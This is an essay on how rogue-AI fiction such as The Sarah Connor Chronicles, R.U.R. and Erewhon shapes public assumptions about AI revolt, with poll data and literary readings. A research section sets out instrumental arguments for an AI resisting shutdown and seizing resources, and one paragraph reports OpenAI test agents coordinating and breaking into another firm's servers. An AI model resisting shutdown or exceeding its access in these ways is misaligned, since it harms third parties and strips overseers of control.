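# How science fiction about rogue AI, such as The Sarah Connor Chronicles, shapes public assumptions about AI revolt

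## Rogue AI stories, the Terminator franchise and the real concern about AI

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resists their attempts to correct it. Writers have told stories about such machines for about 150 years, first in novels and plays and later in film and television. The Terminator films, the best known of these stories, supply much of the imagery people use when they talk about the dangers of AI. It is harder to tell whether the stories also shape people's assumptions about what a real AI would do, and the question requires careful use of terms because the plots differ considerably in what goes wrong.

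The most familiar plot is the AI revolt, or robot uprising, in which machines rise together against humanity. An AI takeover is broader and includes any case in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, whether by force, by stealth, or because people gradually come to depend on them. A story can also feature a rogue AI without a revolt or a takeover, such as a ship's computer that, acting alone, murders its crew.

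### From Erewhon to The Matrix

The fear that a creation might outgrow its maker is older than the computer. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to build a mate for his creature because he thinks their descendants might threaten the human species. Samuel Butler applied the fear to machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which drew on an article he had published in 1863. The novel describes a country that has banned machines, and three of its chapters explain the reasoning behind the ban, which is that machines have advanced so quickly compared with living things that it is safer to stop them early.

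Nothing revolts in *Erewhon*, but the manufactured servants in Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) do. They kill most of humanity and, in the process, lose the secret of how to make more of their own kind. The play also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the danger comes from a single computer, HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship. HAL becomes convinced that the crew's willingness to shut it down puts the mission at risk, and it kills most of them. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer ordered to prevent war links up with its Soviet counterpart and carries out the order by seizing control of the world.

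In *The Terminator* (1984), a computer commands an army of robots. *The Matrix* (1999) begins long after the machines have won, when most people live in a simulation they take for reality and a small resistance fights on.

These works are less alike than their reputation suggests. *R.U.R.* and the Terminator films depict a full revolt, while HAL acts alone. Colossus is an unusual rebel because it takes over the world without a robot uprising and in pursuit of the goal its builders gave it. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), the machines never turn hostile. They follow their instructions to serve people and guard them from harm so thoroughly that humans lose every activity in which they might get hurt. Fiction also has plenty of friendly machines, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*.

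Isabella Hermann's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*, a 2020 German article on AI in science fiction films, uses a distinction from a 2018 study by Irsigler and Orth. They separated "body AI", a humanoid robot with a mind of its own, from "hyper-AI", a system tied to no body that often tries to gain control over people. Irsigler and Orth also concluded that the films lean towards criticism of technology. Many are warnings about losing control, and the benefits appear only as hints, usually in the machine's original purpose.

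### The Terminator premise and the television series

The Terminator franchise has both kinds of AI. Its hyper-AI is Skynet, a military system that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when people try to shut it down. John Connor leads the survivors against its machines. In the first film, Skynet rules the world by 2029 and plans to wipe out humanity. It sends a humanoid robot, the Terminator, back to 1984 to kill John's mother, Sarah Connor, before she can give birth to him. The survivors send back a soldier, Kyle Reese, who protects Sarah and becomes John's father. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) introduces a Terminator that fights for the Connors. The war is fought both in the future and in the viewer's present, where a few people who know what is coming try to prevent it.

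*Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, a television series created by Josh Friedman, continues the story after the second film. It ran for two seasons in 2008 and 2009, with 31 one-hour episodes according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator* entry. Lena Headey replaced Linda Hamilton as Sarah, and Thomas Dekker played John as a teenager. Summer Glau played Cameron, a Terminator on the Connors' side, named after James Cameron, who created the film series.

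The series begins several years after the events of *Terminator 2*, then sends Sarah and John forward in time to 2007. The jump bypasses *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), which is set after Sarah's death from cancer. In 2007 the Connors try to find and stop the creators of the computer program that will become Skynet. Because most of the series takes place before the revolt, while people are still developing Skynet, it has room for questions that a film about the war can pass over, such as what the machines want and who teaches them their goals.

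*The Sarah Connor Chronicles* had a small audience. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes a "meditative, low-key series" with little interest in action, and suggests that its slow plotting or brooding tone may have kept viewers away. It was cancelled shortly before the release of the fourth film, *Terminator Salvation* (2009), which ignores the events of the series. The series is therefore useful as a case study for what it does with the premise, but any influence the franchise has had on the public must have come mainly through the films.

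### How many people know these stories

For CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), interviewers telephoned 1,021 American adults that February and asked them to choose the best film about artificial intelligence from a list of seven. *I, Robot* came first with 27 per cent and *The Terminator* second with 18. One person in five had seen none of the films; Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the exact figure as 19 per cent in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, an international survey of attitudes to AI.

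Probably between 73 and 81 per cent of Americans had seen at least one of the films, before allowing for a sampling error of four points. Votes for the seven films add up to 73 per cent, and 19 per cent of respondents said that they had seen none, which leaves about 8 per cent who neither picked a film nor said that they had seen none. The pollsters also asked people where they would take refuge from the robot army, and evidently saw no need to explain what a robot army was.

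In 2019 the Allensbach Institute surveyed people in Germany for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the country's computer science society. Hermann reports that 76 per cent of respondents knew the name of the Terminator, more than knew any other fictional machine with AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the engineering company Yokogawa, adds that the sample was 1,283 people aged 16 and over, and that 65 per cent knew the name of R2-D2, the small robot from *Star Wars*, and 59 per cent that of K.I.T.T., the talking car from *Knight Rider*.

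The blog post says these machines represent AI in people's minds, which would be a much stronger result. Judging by its title, as cited in Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*, the society's own press release announced only that the Terminator and R2-D2 were the best-known AIs in Germany. That fits Hermann's account and is the safer reading. Two of the three famous machines are loyal helpers, so a German who knew the Terminator very likely knew a friendly robot as well.

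Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304029* (2023), a more recent American survey, asked 2,201 adults online in April whether they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of 25 films and film series about AI. Only 27 per cent had no opinion of the Terminator series or did not know, and 29 per cent gave that answer for *The Matrix*. That share was much higher for newer or less famous titles, at 60 per cent for *M3GAN*, then a recent release, and 67 per cent for *Ghost in the Shell*.

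For *The Matrix*, the share of "no opinion" answers rose from 21 per cent among people under 35 to 44 per cent among those 65 and over. For the Terminator films it rose only from 25 to 33 per cent, so these are among the few films that both generations know. The gap between the sexes was wider, with 35 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men offering no opinion. Even the third film, which the television series skips, is familiar to most people. *Terminator 3*, an undated page on the British site of the polling company YouGov, gives the share who have heard of it as 72 per cent.

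Roughly three-quarters of respondents in each of these surveys recognised the Terminator in some form, but knowing the name or having an opinion of the film series doesn't show that someone has watched it. Hermann thinks this matters less than it might seem, because even people who have never seen the films can hardly avoid the pictures of the robot beside articles about AI, or the jokes about it at conferences and in politicians' remarks. If she is right, people can pick up the image of the killer robot without knowing the plot. None of these polls asked about *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*.

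### What researchers mean by misaligned AI and AI takeover

The concern among AI researchers starts with misalignment rather than revolt. An AI system is misaligned when its working goals differ from those its makers or users intended. This can happen without any ill will, because human values are complicated and a builder has to give the system a simpler target, which it may then pursue in ways the builder would never have accepted. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has used a chess program as an illustration. Suppose the program's only goal is to win at chess, and it is capable enough to plan for events beyond the board. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games, so it serves its goal by preventing the switch-off and by acting against anyone who might attempt it. The program does not have to fear death or resent its operators to behave this way, since "goal" here means only the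 outcome towards which its choices tend.

An AI takeover might happen if a misaligned system were capable enough to act on such plans in the wider world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine need not crave power as some people do, since power would be useful to it for almost any purpose. In his example, a machine designed solely to make as many paperclips as possible would have reason to take control of the world's resources, which it could turn into paperclips, and to keep people from stopping it. People would come to harm because the goal leaves no place for them, much as a builder might flood an anthill without disliking ants. The argument doesn't depend on consciousness, because a system that chooses effective means to its goal has the same effect on the world whether or not it has inner experience. AI systems might also gain control without a war, through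 the economy or the infrastructure people depend on, and slowly enough that the takeover could not be dated to a single day.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that natural selection gave humans their appetite for dominance, that a designed machine would not necessarily share it, and that engineers' safety habits would keep accidents from becoming catastrophes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun sees no reason why anyone would build a drive for self-preservation into a robot. Omohundro's chess program is in effect a counterargument to LeCun, since nobody built such a drive into it and the behaviour follows from the goal of winning. The example does not settle whether real systems would reason this way or how far they could get.

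AI has already misbehaved on a smaller scale, causing a serious security breach but nothing close to a takeover. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. To the company's surprise, the agents began exchanging messages with one another, got online and spent several days breaking into another firm's servers.

### Metaphorical and literal readings

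Viewers can take a film's rogue AI literally, as a prediction of what real machines will do. They can also read it as a metaphor for something human, such as death, cruelty or exploited labour.

In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), for example, an inventor named Nathan keeps a robot woman, Ava, locked up in his house, and she deceives a visitor to escape. Read literally, the film is a warning that an intelligent machine may feign affection and turn on its maker. Hermann prefers to see Ava as an exploited victim who rises up and frees herself from her tormentor. She points out that a film-maker could tell that story without AI, and that the robot only pushes the theme to an extreme. The story would probably stop working, she argues, if Alicia Vikander, who plays Ava, were replaced with Sophia, an existing humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. On this view, the film holds its audience through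 a human drama performed by human actors.

Other scholars give the technology more weight. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, argue that these stories can affect developers, public acceptance and regulation, and want them broadly to reflect "the actual state and possibilities of the technology". Hermann replies that this approach overlooks what film-makers use AI for. Her objection is a good one about film-makers' intentions, but audiences may still draw conclusions about real AI. Someone may understand that *Ex Machina* is about captivity and still leave the cinema slightly more inclined to think that a clever machine would lie to get out.

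## What authors use hostile machines to say about people

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), people run the world government. In the 2020 television adaptation, an AI system named Indra, which humans built to save the world, runs it. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) takes this change as a sign that AI has become a timely metaphor for any system that answers to nobody. She suspects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities prosecute a bank clerk without telling him the charge, would turn the court into an inscrutable AI.

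Indra is a good example because a version without the machine also exists. The writers gave the role of an unaccountable human government to a machine. Human rulers tire, depend on officials who may disobey, and eventually die. A fictional machine need not have these limits, so the writer can push the institution to its extreme and work out in the plot what becomes of the people under it. Writers can do the same with a trait such as cruelty or greed. Hermann reads Skynet and the ruling machine of *The Matrix* as pictures of totalitarian rule that nobody can oppose, though she accepts that such figures also express a fear of runaway technology.

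A critic can find a human vice to match almost any hostile machine, whether or not the author intended one. For several of the best-known stories, the authors left letters, prefaces and interviews that help to show what they meant.

### Butler and the misuse of analogy

In the machine chapters of *Erewhon*, an Erewhonian scholar argues by comparing machines with living things. He observes that a mollusc has little consciousness and that more conscious animals came later, so the lack of consciousness in present machines does not mean that future ones will lack it. Some object that machines cannot reproduce without people. He replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. His argument convinces his countrymen, who ban every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that figure after a long quarrel over whether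 to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen used.

In a letter to Charles Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Butler called the idea that machines would supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory". He explained that he had first developed it for fun, then put it into the novel to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing the difficulties in revealed religion with those in nature.

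Butler gave Darwin several reasons for hiding his target. The novel already contained as much unorthodox religion as he dared to publish. Explaining the target would also have made the argument less plausible, and he was counting on its plausibility to help the book. He also thought a puzzle was funnier and made people think harder. Reviewers who looked for a target wrongly decided that he was mocking Darwin's theory of evolution. Butler corrected them in a new preface (*Preface to Second Edition*, Standard Ebooks), where he described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He still only hinted at which book he meant, and he admitted that he had felt sure readers would miss his intention.

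Butler's satire therefore works differently from the Indra example. He puts the human failing in the scholar's reasoning and in the people who act on it, rather than in the machines. The scholar's conclusion about machines is silly enough, in Butler's view, to expose both.

The evidence for this purpose is unusually good, because Butler wrote the letter soon after the book came out and said much the same in public. However, he feared he had offended the man he was writing to, which gave him a motive to play down anything serious in the chapters. Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, the 1863 New Zealand newspaper article behind the novel, opens with an apparently sober invitation to consider the future of the human race. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that a second newspaper article, which treated machines from another point of view, had led him to the theory of his book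 *Life and Habit* (1877), and he believed that theory to be "quite sound". The theory concerned heredity and memory in living things, so he was not taking back the joke about a machine takeover, but the joke had evidently led him to some serious thinking.

### Labour and profit in R.U.R.

In May 1920, six months before he published his play, Čapek reviewed Jindřich Fleischner's book about work. *Prove You're Not a Robot* (Bolton, 2024) quotes the review, in which Čapek describes machines as "slaves of iron" that had made human slaves unnecessary. The review is better evidence of what was on his mind than anything he said after the play made him famous.

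The Robots of *R.U.R.* are made of artificial flesh, which the factory mixes in vats from a chemical substitute for living matter. One of their two inventors, Old Rossum, wanted to create an artificial man to prove God unnecessary. The other, Young Rossum, was an engineer who wanted a product, so he removed everything from the human design that did not contribute to work. According to Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, Čapek said in the London *Saturday Review* that the old man stood for nineteenth-century scientific materialism and the young one for the modern scientist, who sees experiment as the way to industrial production.

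Young Rossum's method satirizes how an employer sees staff. If output is all that matters in a worker, childhood is a waste, and one of the factory's managers calls it absurd from a technical point of view. The method also removes feeling, though another manager proposes giving the Robots pain because it would prevent accidents. By this standard a Robot is much better than a person, since it does the work of two and a half men.

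Čapek gave the factory's director, Harry Domin, a motive beyond profit. Domin hopes to free everyone from drudgery and turn humanity into an aristocracy served by billions of mechanical serfs. Under his scheme people grow idle and stop having children, while the shareholders press for more Robots and governments buy them as soldiers. Humanity is already dying out when the Robots revolt, and they spare only Alquist, the factory's builder, who still works with his hands.

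Čapek objected strongly to reading the play's revolt as a story about machines. *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), a translation of his 1935 newspaper column, responds to news of a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world. In it, he refused "any responsibility" for the thought that love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels, and called it either an overvaluation of mechanics or an insult to life. His own Robots rebel while striving for a soul. Their leader, Radius, has an enlarged brain and tells the human Helena that he wants to be master over others, which is more or less what Domin wanted for mankind. The Robots become dangerous as they become more like the people who made them.

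Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* is a comment on labour and profit, but people disagreed about its meaning from the start. The Spectator (1923) reported on a debate at St Martin's Theatre in London that June. The writer G. K. Chesterton assumed the play was about industry and capitalism, while another speaker, Commander Kenworthy, saw lessons about the madness of war and the need for internationalism. Čapek replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*), and he thought the critics had paid too much attention to one of his devices.

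The Czech novelist Ivan Klíma offers a broader account in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, arguing that Čapek distrusted anyone who wanted to remake the world by a single great act, whether through a revolution, a miracle drug or a Robot. In *R.U.R.*, Alquist speaks for the alternative when he says that it is better to lay one brick than to make plans that are too grand. Klíma's interpretation explains why Domin has such generous motives, which a satire on greed alone would not need. Bolton cautions that Čapek lets his characters offer competing explanations of the Robots and never favors one. Alquist's remark may be close to Čapek's view, but a character's line is not enough to establish that.

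### Hatred in Ellison and capitalism in Chiang

In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the great powers build computers to run a world war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers, AM, becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone on Earth except five prisoners. By the time the story begins, AM has been torturing them for 109 years.

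The newsletter The Multidisciplined groups AM and Skynet as hostile AIs, but attributes Skynet's decision to cold calculation and describes AM as malevolent. This difference affects what each machine can stand for. A general could follow Skynet's reasons for attacking, whereas AM gains nothing by its cruelty. It hates people because they gave it a mind and hardly anything to do with it except kill. Human hatred usually ends when the hater tires or the victim dies, but Ellison's AM never tires, and it keeps its prisoners alive so that it can go on hurting them. When the narrator helps to kill the other four out of mercy, AM changes his body so that he can never kill himself.

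The story gives reasonable grounds for reading AM as a representation of human hatred, since its builders made it for a war and filled it with data for killing. But the story is weaker evidence of Ellison's intentions than Butler's letter is of Butler's, and a reader could equally take the story as a warning against handing a war to computers.

In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang said that most fears about AI, and about technology in general, are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use it against us. He had made part of this argument in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, which responded to Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries, keeps getting better at it and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already behave this way when they pursue growth regardless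 of the harm they do. He argued that when their founders try to imagine a superintelligence, they imagine a company like their own with nothing to restrain it.

Chiang's claim explains why certain stories convince people, but not why authors write them. It fits *R.U.R.* well, with its shareholders and cheap labour. It fits AM poorly, because rival states built AM for war and nobody in the story is trying to make money. Skynet is also a military project, although a contractor builds it. Chiang did say "most" fears, so these may be exceptions. Finding the source of a fear also doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, since a company under pressure to grow could be the sort of organisation that builds a dangerous machine.

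Chiang's own fiction about AI has no uprisings. In his novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people raise digital creatures as pets and have to decide what they owe the creatures after the company that made them closes. The creatures are in danger because there is no longer a market for them.

### James Cameron's accounts of The Terminator

Cameron had the image for *The Terminator* before he had any theme. In *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, an interview with the British Film Institute shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, he recalled lying ill with a fever in a cheap hotel in Rome in 1981. He dreamed of a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire, and when he woke he used the hotel's stationery to draw it cut in half and dragging itself along the floor with a kitchen knife. He also said that the character owed as much to the relentless killers of late-1970s slasher films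 as to science fiction.

The Skynet story supplied a reason for this killer to be in Los Angeles. When The Hollywood Reporter asked Cameron in 2017 whether his opinion of AI had changed since he first had the idea, he said he had only wanted "a plot mechanism" to bring an enemy from the future so that he could film in the city's streets (Skydance, *James Cameron Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). This was practical on a budget of $6.4 million, because filming one man walking through a present-day city costs less than showing a future war.

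James Cameron has said that Terminator "isn't about machines. It's about our tendency to become machines." He made the remark to The Ringer for the thirtieth anniversary of *Terminator 2* in 2021, according to the entertainment news site CBR. He was talking about the T-1000, the liquid-metal Terminator that spends most of the second film disguised as a Los Angeles policeman. His co-writer William Wisher said the disguise was practical because a police officer can go anywhere without being questioned. Cameron said he was having fun with an authority figure, but also making the point that people can learn to have no compassion and so become terminators themselves.

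James Cameron had made the same argument more harshly in Rebecca Keegan's book about him, *The Futurist* (2010). He said the films were about people losing touch with their humanity, which lets them brutalise one another, and not really about future machines killing the human race. His example was the police, who he said come to see everyone else as stupid, weak or evil, and numb themselves to do the job. In *Terminator 2*, the machine in police uniform looks human but feels nothing, while the older model, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, was built to kill but learns to care about a boy.

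Cameron has since talked about the films as a forecast. PC Gamer's *Terminator creator James Cameron says AI isn't going to take over Hollywood* quotes him telling the Canadian broadcaster CTV News in 2023, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen!" He also described an arms race in which each country builds military AI because its rivals will, and computers then fight too fast for people to de-escalate.

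In 2025 James Cameron told Rolling Stone that he still saw a danger of "a Terminator-style apocalypse" if someone combined AI with weapons, including nuclear ones. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* reports that he was less certain about the remedy. He suggested keeping a human in the loop, but said that humans are fallible too and that their mistakes have already brought the world close to nuclear war. His other two threats were nuclear weapons and the damage to the climate and the natural world. He added that superintelligence might even be the answer, though he was not predicting it.

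Cameron's statements conflict if taken literally. In 2010 he denied that the films were really about machines killing us, but in 2023 he claimed to have warned us of something close to that. Distinguishing the two machines resolves some of the conflict. He was describing the Terminator, a body without compassion, when he made the comparison with a policeman or a soldier, while his warnings were about Skynet.

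Cameron's warnings are also largely about people. In the 2017 interview he said that a business that builds a machine smarter than a human will teach it greed, and that a defence department will teach it to kill. By 2023 he was saying that the military would teach it paranoia. The machine gets its human vice from its developers in these warnings, rather than from a film-maker as in the metaphor. There is therefore no contradiction between the two, although his 2010 denial was too sweeping.

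It is harder to rule out that hindsight shaped these remarks, which all date from 2010 or later, at least 26 years after the first film. In the 2017 interview, Cameron was promoting a new Terminator film co-written by Josh Friedman, the creator of *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, and had an obvious interest in presenting the story as newly relevant. He said that what had been science fiction in the 1980s was now imminent, and cited the fears of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. PC Gamer's writer remembers the original as a very good action film that did not seem much like a cautionary tale at the time.

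The films are better evidence than the interviews, because Cameron could not revise them later. In the 1984 film, Kyle Reese tells Sarah that people trusted the defence computers to run everything, and that the system then saw all humans as a threat and decided their fate in a microsecond. Cameron described much the same danger, including its speed, in 2023 and 2025. The metaphor is plainer in the 1991 film, where the Terminator tells John that it is in people's nature to destroy themselves. In the closing narration, Sarah hopes that people can learn the value of human life if a machine can.

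Both themes were therefore on screen long before the interviews, but the emphasis on AI probably came later. Cameron told the BFI that in the early 1980s a nuclear war had seemed "very possible, even likely", and that he thought everyone who ignored the threat was delusional. On this account, a warning from 1984 would have been mainly about nuclear weapons and giving up the decision to use them. His remark about the plot mechanism does not disprove that the film was a warning, since a device he chose to save money could still draw on what frightened him.

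One work can be both a metaphor and a warning, but it has to succeed at each separately. The T-1000 works as a comment on the police if some officers do lose their compassion, whatever robots turn out to be like. Skynet works as a warning only if real military systems could fail in a similar way, and Cameron's insight into people is not evidence that those systems could. Cameron himself talks about machines in both ways. When asked in 2017 whether the machines would ever win, he said they already had, and pointed to the number of people looking at their phones in any airport or restaurant. A few answers later he discussed the danger of weaponised AI.

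### Drama or forecast

Hermann's main argument in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) is that science fiction "tells dramas for a human audience" and is neither foresight nor an assessment of technology. A drama needs characters who want things and can oppose one another, so writers make their AI autonomous or human-like. In an earlier essay, *Terminator won't save us* (2018), written for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, she wrote that the AI in such stories has to become almighty, magical or mystical to serve the story. She described real AI as a technical tool for jobs such as translation and cancer detection.

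That contrast is dated now that companies run AI agents, but even if real machines became as capable as Skynet, a writer would still shape them to suit the scene. The skeleton with the kitchen knife is frightening because it keeps coming after someone who is on the floor, and Cameron could draw it without having a view about military computing.

One weakness of the argument is that it leaves the human meaning so open. In 2018 Hermann read *The Terminator* as a story about the desire for a saviour, and in 2024 she read Skynet as a symbol of oppressive government. Cameron prefers to see the loss of compassion as the subject. All three readings are plausible and compatible, but if a film can mean so many things about people, it is hard to insist that it means nothing about technology. Hermann does not quite insist on this, as she accepts in the 2018 essay that science fiction draws on real discussions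 of AI and its dangers, and that in this respect one can read it as a kind of technology assessment.

Other writers put more weight on what science fiction can teach us about technology. Määttä, Bodén and Godhe (2021), in *A Conversation on AI, Science Fiction, and Work*, cite Karl-Heinz Steinmüller's view that the genre has become "a unique medium for discussing science and technology, their prospects and hazards". Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, tried to counter the killer-robot image by looking at more fiction. They interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works to find themes relevant to AI in the near future. Such a project makes sense only if some of the fiction is informative about technology, whatever its authors intended.

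Some authors did mean to predict the future. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in a 1993 essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He also wrote novels about the subject. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) describes how Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists while making *2001*, but this shows only that he wanted HAL to be credible. Jack Williamson meant *With Folded Hands* as a warning about technology, though not as a prediction of robot servants. He traced the story to the period just after the atomic bomb, when he had begun to worry that inventions made with the best intentions could prove disastrous in the long run.

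Hermann's thesis is therefore too strong as a description of what every author intends, and the evidence for it is uneven. Butler and Čapek left statements from around the time they were writing. Cameron's statements came decades later and support more than one reading, and for Ellison the evidence is the story itself. The thesis works better as a rule for interpretation, since a murderous machine in a story does not show that the author expected one.

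### What audiences do with the author's purpose

Some readers deliberately ignore the author's message. Stepney (2019), a computer scientist, said at the start of her essay on *R.U.R.* that she would not discuss whether the Robots were metaphors, because she was interpreting them as "actual physical robots". She chose to read the play as science fiction, and an invented world has to make sense on its own terms before it can represent anything else.

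More often the author's purpose never reaches the audience. Butler concealed his in *Erewhon*, and readers kept taking the machine chapters at face value even after he explained himself in the second edition. One was Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who cited the book in 1951 when he predicted that machines would take control. Heffernan uses this example to criticise literal readings of fiction. English-speaking audiences saw an altered version of Čapek's play. According to Bolton, the first translation, of 1922–23, left out whole characters, including Damon, a leader of the revolt who later offers himself for dissection in the hope of saving his kind.

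Most people who saw *Terminator 2* in 1991 can't have known Cameron's views on the police, which he gave to Keegan for a book published 19 years later. They could have inferred something similar from the T-1000's police uniform and Sarah's closing words. But they could just as easily have come away remembering the opening, in which machines roll over a field of human skulls.

This happened to Čapek in his lifetime. By 1935 the public imagined robots as metal figures full of wires and cogwheels, and engineers had begun to build some. Čapek said in his column that he had written the play to protest against the "mechanical superstition" of the age, and that the only honour he claimed was that of having been defeated.

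## The machines of The Sarah Connor Chronicles and what they stand for

Josh Friedman was 36 when he sold *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*. He already had the ideas for the jump forward in time and a protector Terminator the teenage John Connor could fall in love with. Five days after the sale, he learned that he had kidney cancer. In *Josh Friedman On James Cameron, Cancer, And Cancellation*, an interview with the film magazine Empire fifteen years after the series ended, he said he put off the writing to have surgery, then told a therapist he did not know why he should go back to "the scary robot show". She told him to sit down and see what came out.

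Friedman first typed a voiceover for Sarah that included the lines "I will die and so will you. Death gives no man a pass." While writing it, he realised that the Terminators, which never stop or sleep, were "avatars for mortality and death". He decided that Sarah would jump past the date on which cancer should have killed her, without knowing whether it was still in her body. Friedman says he never stopped wondering the same about himself. He was wary of explaining the idea in those terms to the Fox network, and the voiceover disappeared about a week before the first broadcast.

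A story like this one can become neater in memory over fifteen years, but Friedman said something similar while he was making the series. At Comic-Con before the second season, he told the science fiction site io9 that the show was about "what are you going to do with your day knowing you're going to die". He also said in the interview that "Skynet is probably inevitable". He explained that the Connors think they can stop it but fans know they won't, and that he was more interested in whether John would become the person the survivors needed.

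The episodes support his account. In the second, Cameron, the protector Terminator, tells Sarah that she would have died of cancer in 2005 if she had not travelled forward in time. In another, a Terminator replaces an engineer who has survived cancer, and Sarah recognises the copy because it lacks his surgical scars. Late in the second season, she finds a lump in her breast and takes it for the tumour she has been dreading, but it is a transmitter that a man working for her enemies put there.

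Friedman also drew on being a parent. He had an 18-month-old when he pitched the series, and his pitch was that every parent thinks their child is the Messiah and that the child's death would be the death of the world. When Houldsworth (2007), in *The Other Terminator 3*, asked about a school massacre in an early version of the pilot, Friedman said he had written it while he and his wife were discussing sending their child to school.

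### Cromartie and Cameron

Of the show's machines, Cromartie, the Terminator that hunts John through the first season and part of the second, comes closest to a plain symbol of death. It takes its name from a teacher it impersonates in the pilot. Friedman told io9 that these machines have no real names and that people just need something to call them. He had also decided to keep the word "Terminator" out of the dialogue, after noticing how rarely anyone in *The Sopranos* said "Mafia". Sarah finally says "Terminator" in the last episode.

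The Connors take the Terminator Cromartie's head off in the pilot, but the head finds its body. The machine then has a scientist regrow its skin, kills him and takes his eyes. At the end of the first season, it kills more than 20 FBI agents at a motel, in a scene filmed from the bottom of the swimming pool as the bodies fall in. Nobody can bargain with it or give it a reason to stop. In the second-to-last episode, another Terminator shoots Derek Reese, John's uncle and a soldier from the future, without build-up. Friedman took a similar view of Derek's death. When Gizmodo asked him in *Josh Friedman Talks The Philosophy Of Sarah Connor* whether Derek had a death wish, he replied, "I think when you fight Terminators you eventually get killed."

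Cameron looks like a teenage girl and passes as John's sister. Skynet's side modelled her on Allison Young, a resistance fighter she killed. The adult John later reprogrammed her and sent her back in time to protect his younger self. Friedman regarded the first film as a love story and the second as a story about a father and son. He wanted a relationship the films had not tried, so he made the protector a love interest who forms a triangle with John and his mother. He said that, apart from a child's death, parents most fear the child growing away from them towards somebody else.

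The relationship also raises the question of how much a person should depend on a machine. Friedman suggested to io9 that growing up beside Cameron might make John more dependent on machines. The second season explores this through Jesse, a sailor from a future in which the adult John has withdrawn from people and communicates only through Cameron. Jesse travels back to separate them and save humanity from Cameron's influence. She is human, but her scheme is the cruellest in this part of the plot. She recruits a girl, Riley, to become John's girlfriend, intending Cameron to kill her so that John will turn against the machine. When Riley discovers the plan, Jesse kills her.

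Jesse still has reason to worry. After a car bomb damages Cameron's processor, she tries to kill John, and he and Sarah trap her between two trucks to remove the chip. John puts it back against his mother's wishes, and Cameron overrides the order to kill him. David Hines, reviewing the series for the magazine Strange Horizons, picked out a quieter scene from the first season. Cameron befriends a ballet teacher to get information, then leaves once she has it, passing the men on their way to kill the woman. Viewers hear a scream and gunshots while Cameron keeps walking. Her mission gives her no reason to turn round, though she does not hate the teacher. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes her as moving towards an "inhuman but decidedly sentient personhood", which fits both her devotion to John and her indifference to the teacher's murder.

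### Catherine Weaver and the education of John Henry

Catherine Weaver, who runs the technology company ZeiraCorp, is a liquid-metal Terminator that has replaced the original Weaver. Hines notes the strong implication that it killed her. The machine has to keep the woman's young daughter, Savannah, as part of its disguise. Savannah is frightened by the change in her mother's behaviour, so Weaver takes her to a child psychologist. These scenes are partly a comedy of manners about a killer obliged to play mother, but they also raise the question of whether someone can be a parent just by acting like one. Weaver gets better at acting like a mother without becoming any gentler, and in one episode she massacres the staff of a factory.

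Weaver's main project is John Henry, an AI that her engineers develop from a chess computer. During a power cut, it takes the building's generator power to protect itself, and Dr Sherman, the psychologist working with it, dies as a result. James Ellison, a former FBI agent who works for Weaver, is appalled that the staff have never taught John Henry right from wrong. Weaver persuades him to teach it.

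By then John Henry has Cromartie's old body. Sarah destroyed Cromartie's processor, and Ellison recovered the body for Weaver without knowing what she was. Garret Dillahunt plays both characters, so viewers see John Henry learn to play games with the face of a relentless killer. According to Christianity Today's *Terminator odds and ends* (2009), Ellison teaches John Henry that it is wrong to let someone die and bases the rule on his own religious belief.

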